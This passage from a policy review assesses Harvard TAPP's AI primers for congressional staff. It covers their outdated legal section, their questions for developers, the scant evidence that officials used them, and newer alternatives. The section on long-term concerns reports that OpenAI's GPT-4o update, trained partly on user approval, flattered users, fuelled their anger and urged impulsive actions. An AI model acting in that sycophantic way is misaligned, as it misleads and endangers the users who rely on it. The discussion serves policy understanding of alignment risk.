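Abail and colleagues also state that OpenAI spent over $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3. Li gives the same figure in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an article for the cloud company Lambda, but as an estimate of what the training would cost on the cheapest rented cloud processors, not what OpenAI paid.

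The entry attributes the heavy footprint to the growing number of parameters (a model's weights). Patterson and colleagues found that this number is a poor guide to emissions. Google's Switch Transformer had 1,500 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but training it produced about 59 tonnes, roughly a ninth as much. It uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each piece of text. They also found that the choice of model, data centre and processor could together reduce emissions by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The primer omits this finding, which would be the most useful one to an official, even though most of the authors worked at Google and its models do well in the comparison.

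Masley's *Training AI models doesn't emit that much* criticises such comparisons in general for making training emissions seem unreasonably large. That is a fair objection to the 460 flights, but it does not settle how much AI adds to emissions overall, because running models also takes energy. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by chipmaker NVIDIA that 80 to 90 percent of machine learning work is running models, not training them.

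### Questions for a developer

The 2020 appendix turns most of the concerns into questions about a particular system. They include:

- Can a human override the system's actions and decisions?
- What level of performance makes the product ready for the market?
- What are the alternatives to automating this task, including non-technical ones?
- Do users know that they are interacting with AI and not a human?
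- Could someone repurpose the system for discrimination, or "weaponize" it in other ways?
- Is the AI foreseeably capable of taking human life, and if so, what protections exist?

The override question is one of the best in the series because it has follow-ups. Santus and colleagues suggest asking what information operators receive for deciding when to step in, what training they get and whether it is compulsory. A company can easily answer yes to the main question, but the follow-ups help an official find out whether the override would work in practice, since an operator who cannot tell that something is wrong has no reason to use it.

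None of the questions is specifically about false information, and none is about the alignment problem, which Santus and colleagues introduced on the previous page. An official using these questions could ask whether someone can stop the system, but would have no prompt to ask how the developer knows it is pursuing the intended goal.

### The passage on long-term concerns

Both editions discuss alignment under the heading "Long-Term Concerns", after the other risks. The passage is one paragraph in 2020 and two in 2023. It first says that nearer-term issues "require our immediate attention", then introduces the singularity, which it defines as the point when artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Both teams say the singularity is conjecture and may never happen. They then ask how to align AI systems with humanity's values and goals, and whether people should build towards the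 singularity at all, given the risks and uncertainty.

The second question is the most radical in any of the AI issues, because one possible answer is to stop. Neither edition says who might decide this or how a government could enforce it. The definition does not help, because it treats intelligence as a single quantity that machines will overtake at one moment. Computers passed people at chess in the 1990s, at Go in 2016, and at other tasks since.

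The larger problem is that the passage presents alignment as a concern that depends on the singularity. A system does not have to be cleverer than people to pursue the wrong goal. For example, OpenAI wanted its GPT-4o update to be helpful but trained it partly on users' approval, which is not the same thing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which raised safety concerns about mental health. Similarly, the résumé screener in both editions learned to imitate past hiring when the employer wanted good candidates. Both teams listed this alignment failure among present harms but classified it as bias.

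Abail and colleagues added a warning in 2023 against "unrealistic expectations or hype" about the singularity. They point out that there are significant profit motives for promoting the idea, and that portraying it as a race makes it easier to justify large public funding. This is useful advice for anyone judging a company's request for money, but a profit motive is a reason to check a claim, not evidence that it is false. Companies can also profit from the opposite message, since regulators are less likely to restrict a product if they think its worst dangers are remote.

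### Whether present harms should have come first

The warning came during a public argument about AI's risks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which both editions list among the organisations working on AI risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of the industry replied that the letter added to the hype and ignored harm that AI was already doing, including the exploitation of workers. The primer is closer to the critics' position, though it also raises the question of whether to build such systems at all.

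There is a good case for covering present harms before the singularity, as both editions do. Journalists and researchers had documented biased hiring software and false matches in facial recognition, which were already harming people. Existing agencies could also act. Both editions note that the Department of Transportation oversees autonomous vehicles and the Department of Health and Human Services oversees health applications. No agency was responsible for the singularity, and a busy official could do little about it. Work on present harms can also help later, because human oversight and testing are useful for more capable systems too.

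The case against the primer is that legislation and new agencies take years, so officials have to start work before a danger is fully visible. An official who read in the primer in April 2023 that AGI was not foreseeable and that alignment was a long-term concern had little reason to start. Within about two years, OpenAI had to withdraw a model because of an alignment failure, and within four, leading models largely met the primer's own definition of AGI.

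This may matter next for continual learning. Today's frozen weights limit what AI can do, but they also mean that people use the same model the developer tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that safety evaluations fail when systems learn after release. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* likewise points to serious implications for alignment research that assumes frozen weights. Officials who wait until such systems are common to ask how to test them will probably be too late.

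Santus, Abail and their colleagues were right to put documented harms first but wrong to treat alignment as a separate and distant subject. They should have included it among the main concerns, used the résumé screener as an example, and added a question about it for developers to the appendix.

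## Who has used the factsheets and how useful they are now

TAPP wrote the factsheets for people who have little technical help of their own. Most congressional staff are generalists who cover many subjects. In *Laura Manley on Congressional Science and Technology Expertise* (2020), Manley, then TAPP's director, told House appropriators that a typical member who hired the maximum number of staff in 2018 could pay them about $57,000 each. She added that congressional offices had wanted 100 science fellows from one well-known programme, which could fund only 33. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior staff called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had.

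### Congress's own advisers

Congress once had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, it produced about 750 reports and papers in just over two decades. Supporters found them balanced and authoritative, but critics said that they took too long for the pace of legislation, that some were biased and that other bodies could do the work. Congress ended the office's funding in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive it, but the final budget did not include the money.

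Two other agencies now do most of this work. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers questions from members and committees. In fiscal year 2020, it responded to 35,584 requests by email and 28,715 by telephone, wrote 2,575 confidential memoranda, and served 99 percent of member and standing committee offices, according to the *CRS Annual Report Fiscal Year 2020*. It also runs seminars for staff. *CRS Seminars on Disruptive Technologies* (2020) lists eight topics, four of which (AI, gene editing, batteries and quantum technology) overlap with TAPP's series.

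The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team of 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. The team also writes short explainers much like the factsheets. One of them, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2020) on CRISPR, covers gene editing, which TAPP had covered ten months earlier.

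But Miesen and Manley (2021) report in *Building a 21st Century Congress*, a TAPP paper, that GAO gives requests from individual members the lowest priority and that these requests had gone unanswered for years. They also found that Congress lacked a dedicated source of quick answers on science, so staff relied on colleagues who worked for committees. A free explainer that nobody has to request is therefore useful, particularly to a new member's office.

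The factsheets cannot solve the main problem that TAPP identified. In *Testimony of Laura Manley Before the United States House Committee on Science*, Manley drew on consultations with more than 140 people to argue that Congress had plenty of information but too few people able to absorb it. Without some expertise in the office, staff struggled to choose between experts who disagreed. The same research led TAPP to propose a steadier supply of accessible briefing material, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Kennedy School researchers publish a detailed examination of congressional tech expertise* (2019). The factsheets fit that proposal. They can prepare a generalist to talk to an expert, but the generalist still has to decide which expert to believe.

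### The evidence of use

The only known evidence that officials used the series is one case of distribution by another organisation. There are no known citations, reports by a named official or office of using an issue, or effects on a law.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, posted the introduction to *5G* by Gorman, Yen and Simpson on its website. Gorman was a fellow there, so this was a contributor's employer publicising the work rather than an outside organisation discovering it. The posting may have reached people who did not follow the Belfer Center, but there are no figures for how many.

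Simple web searches turn up no congressional hearing record or Congressional Research Service report that cites a factsheet. This is only weak evidence that none does, because such searches often miss footnotes in long documents. It is unclear whether GAO reports, state legislative analyses, foreign parliaments or university course lists cite the series.

The closest thing to a report of use comes from the publisher, the Belfer Center (2019), which wrote in its annual report that TAPP had "responded to requests from members of Congress and other policymakers" by publishing the factsheets. This suggests some demand, but the Center did not name the members or say whether they read the factsheets. It also called the factsheets "definitive primers", a stronger claim than TAPP made in the factsheets themselves.

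TAPP trained members of Congress and their staff in April 2019, two months before the first factsheets came out. The session covered competition and antitrust enforcement among large technology companies. It shows that TAPP could reach the intended readers of the factsheets, but not that those readers used them.

TAPP's accounts of its own work add little. The launch statement, the Belfer Center's *New Publication Series*, describes the readers as members of Congress and their staff, and the aim as bringing them "up to speed at a conversational level". (It also lists a factsheet on solar geoengineering, which brings the known total to at least fifteen issues.) By 2021 the Belfer Center was describing the readers more broadly as policymakers and their staffs. Neither that year's summary nor the director's letters for the two previous years gives numbers of readers or downloads, and the Belfer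 Center's (2020) letter does not mention the factsheets.

Manley's two statements to House committees do not mention them either, although TAPP had already published several. Both statements were about staffing and institutions, so the omission is less significant than it may seem. The testimony can be traced to TAPP's research on congressional expertise, but no similar link to Congress is known for the factsheets.

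### Why use would leave few traces

Staff rarely cite background reading. Someone who learns from a factsheet what a neural network is will probably cite a statute or a government report in the memo that follows, and the memo may never become public. If a member at a hearing asked a company whether a human could override its system, nobody could tell whether the question came from the 2020 AI factsheet, a lobbyist or common sense.

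Because of ethics rules, other ways of teaching staff leave more evidence than the factsheets, which can be downloaded without filing a form. When a private organisation pays for a U.S. House employee's trip, one of its officers must complete a House disclosure form. The House's public records therefore include MIT's invitation to an AI seminar for senior congressional staff, held from 31 March to 2 April 2026.

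Some staff may well have read the factsheets without any record of it. That would explain why evidence is scarce, but it doesn't show that the series had influence. TAPP could have counted downloads, surveyed readers or asked the members who had requested the issues whether they helped. If it did any of this, its published accounts don't include the results.

### A legal section from mid-2022

The part on strategies and regulations in the 2023 AI primer has aged worst, and some of it was already out of date when the primer was published.

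| Measure | Description in the primer | Position in April 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Draft legislation | Draft | In force since August 2024, with obligations that start in stages |
| EU Digital Services Act | Passed by Parliament, awaiting Council approval | Approved in October 2022 and in force since November | Fully applicable since February 2024 |
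| AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | "Released" on one page, in development on another | Version 1.0 released in January 2023 | Voluntary; NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024 |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | One of two bills closest to becoming federal AI regulation | Lapsed in January 2023 | Reintroduced in September 2023, but not enacted |
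| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | The other of those two bills | Lapsed in January 2023 | Not enacted |

The entry on the AI Act was fair when published but is now out of date. The other descriptions were already wrong or contradictory when published. The two American bills had lapsed by April 2023, because unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress.

Much of the section describes the law as it stood in mid-2022, about ten months before publication, and the footnotes suggest why. Abail and colleagues took many entries from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's policy database, which they consulted on 6 June 2022. For the NIST framework, they cited a concept paper from December 2021. They evidently added some newer material, such as the White House's October 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, without revising the older entries.

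The primer also appears to list one document twice. It has separate entries for *Automated Vehicles 3.0*, dated 2017, and *Preparing for the Future of Transportation*, dated 2016. The footnote to the second links to an October 2018 Department of Transportation file whose name contains both titles.

A staff member in December 2026 needs an updated account of European law. The AI Act's bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so anyone advising on them should check the current dates.

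The U.S. Congress still has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Transformer reported in December 2026 that members had proposed three major bills on the most advanced systems, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The primer is relevant to those proposals because Abail and colleagues write in it that AI is too broad for a single governing body to regulate easily, and that the right rules may depend on the application. That is a good argument for leaving self-driving cars to transport officials and diagnostic software to health officials. It is less convincing for a general-purpose model, which may both write software and give medical advice, and whose most serious dangers are not the responsibility of any one agency.

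The primer's figures on legislation are also still useful as a warning against printing lists of pending federal bills. Abail and colleagues report that only 2 percent of AI bills became law at the federal level, compared with 20 percent in the states, so most bills on such a list will soon have failed. A link to a regularly updated page would have served readers better.

### The AI issues as reading in December 2026

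Staff members new to AI could still learn from parts of these documents. The explanations of rule-based systems, machine learning and training data are mostly sound, and the discussion of bias, privacy and labour describes problems that officials still face. The 2020 appendix is still the best preparation for meeting a company that wants to sell an AI system to a government agency.

The factsheets are a poor guide to the most capable models. They do not explain how developers train a chatbot, they treat general AI as a distant prospect, and they leave out cyberattacks and biological weapons. Someone who relied on them to prepare for a hearing on any current proposal would therefore miss most of the reasons for it.

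A reader with an hour would do well to read the 2020 questions and the 2023 public purpose considerations, and to skip the 2023 legal section. The older factsheet is still more useful than the 2023 update for some purposes, so the update does not fully supersede it.

### Three alternatives

Several newer guides are aimed at similar readers. They differ mainly in how much time they demand and how they treat severe risks.

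Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) covers ten technologies in more than 220 pages, including 16 on AI. It is the third annual edition. Its editors revise the structure as well as the text, and have moved quantum computing from the semiconductor chapter to a new chapter on quantum technologies. Senior science and engineering faculty led the reviews of each field. Stanford also reports briefing officials in Congress, the White House and several departments, and running multi-day boot camps for congressional staff. Participants can question the experts, so these sessions do more than a document can to address Manley's point about absorbing information.

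The Future of Life Institute's *The Policymaker's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) fits on one page and was written for new members of Congress and their staff. It too went out of date quickly. It was published on 13 January 2025 and presents President Biden's executive order on AI as current policy. President Trump revoked the order a week later, but the page still lists it.

The guide's great advantage is that it names severe risks directly. It defines loss of control as a superintelligent system acting unpredictably or against human intentions, and it also covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the concentration of power. Its entry on weapons is muddled, though. It describes AI "accidentally" causing the release of dangerous substances, but its example, an experiment in which researchers used AI to identify 40,000 chemical weapon compounds, is mainly a warning about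 deliberate misuse. The institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, campaigns for stricter control of AI.

The Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats* is a web page of about 3,000 words. It divides AI into the same three approaches as the 2023 primer, but it also explains how chatbots are trained, which the primer does not, including the stage at which a model learns from examples of good answers. The page also explains that a chatbot does not remember a conversation, so the software resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one, along with instructions the user may never see.

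This is the best of the three for understanding the tools that officials themselves use. Its practical advice on testing includes asking how performance changes across languages and whether an adversary could manipulate the system. But it does not discuss general AI or loss of control. It also has no visible date, so readers cannot easily tell how current its list of AI's limitations is.

| Guide | Length | Updating | Severe AI risk |
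|---|---|---|---|
| AI & Machine Learning primer | 27 pages | None since April 2023 | A short passage on long-term concerns |
| Stanford Emerging Technology Review | Over 220 pages, 16 on AI | Annual | Foreword warns of AI-enabled disasters in nuclear command and control |
| Future of Life Institute guide | One page | Still describes policy as of January 2025 | Loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons and concentration of power |
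| AI for Diplomats | About 3,000 words | No visible date | Misuse and accidental escalation, but not loss of control |

A new staff member could read *AI for Diplomats* and the one-page guide in half an hour and learn how a chatbot works and which dangers Congress is debating. The Stanford review suits someone who will work on technology for a whole session. For the status of a bill, calling the Congressional Research Service is better than relying on any of these documents.
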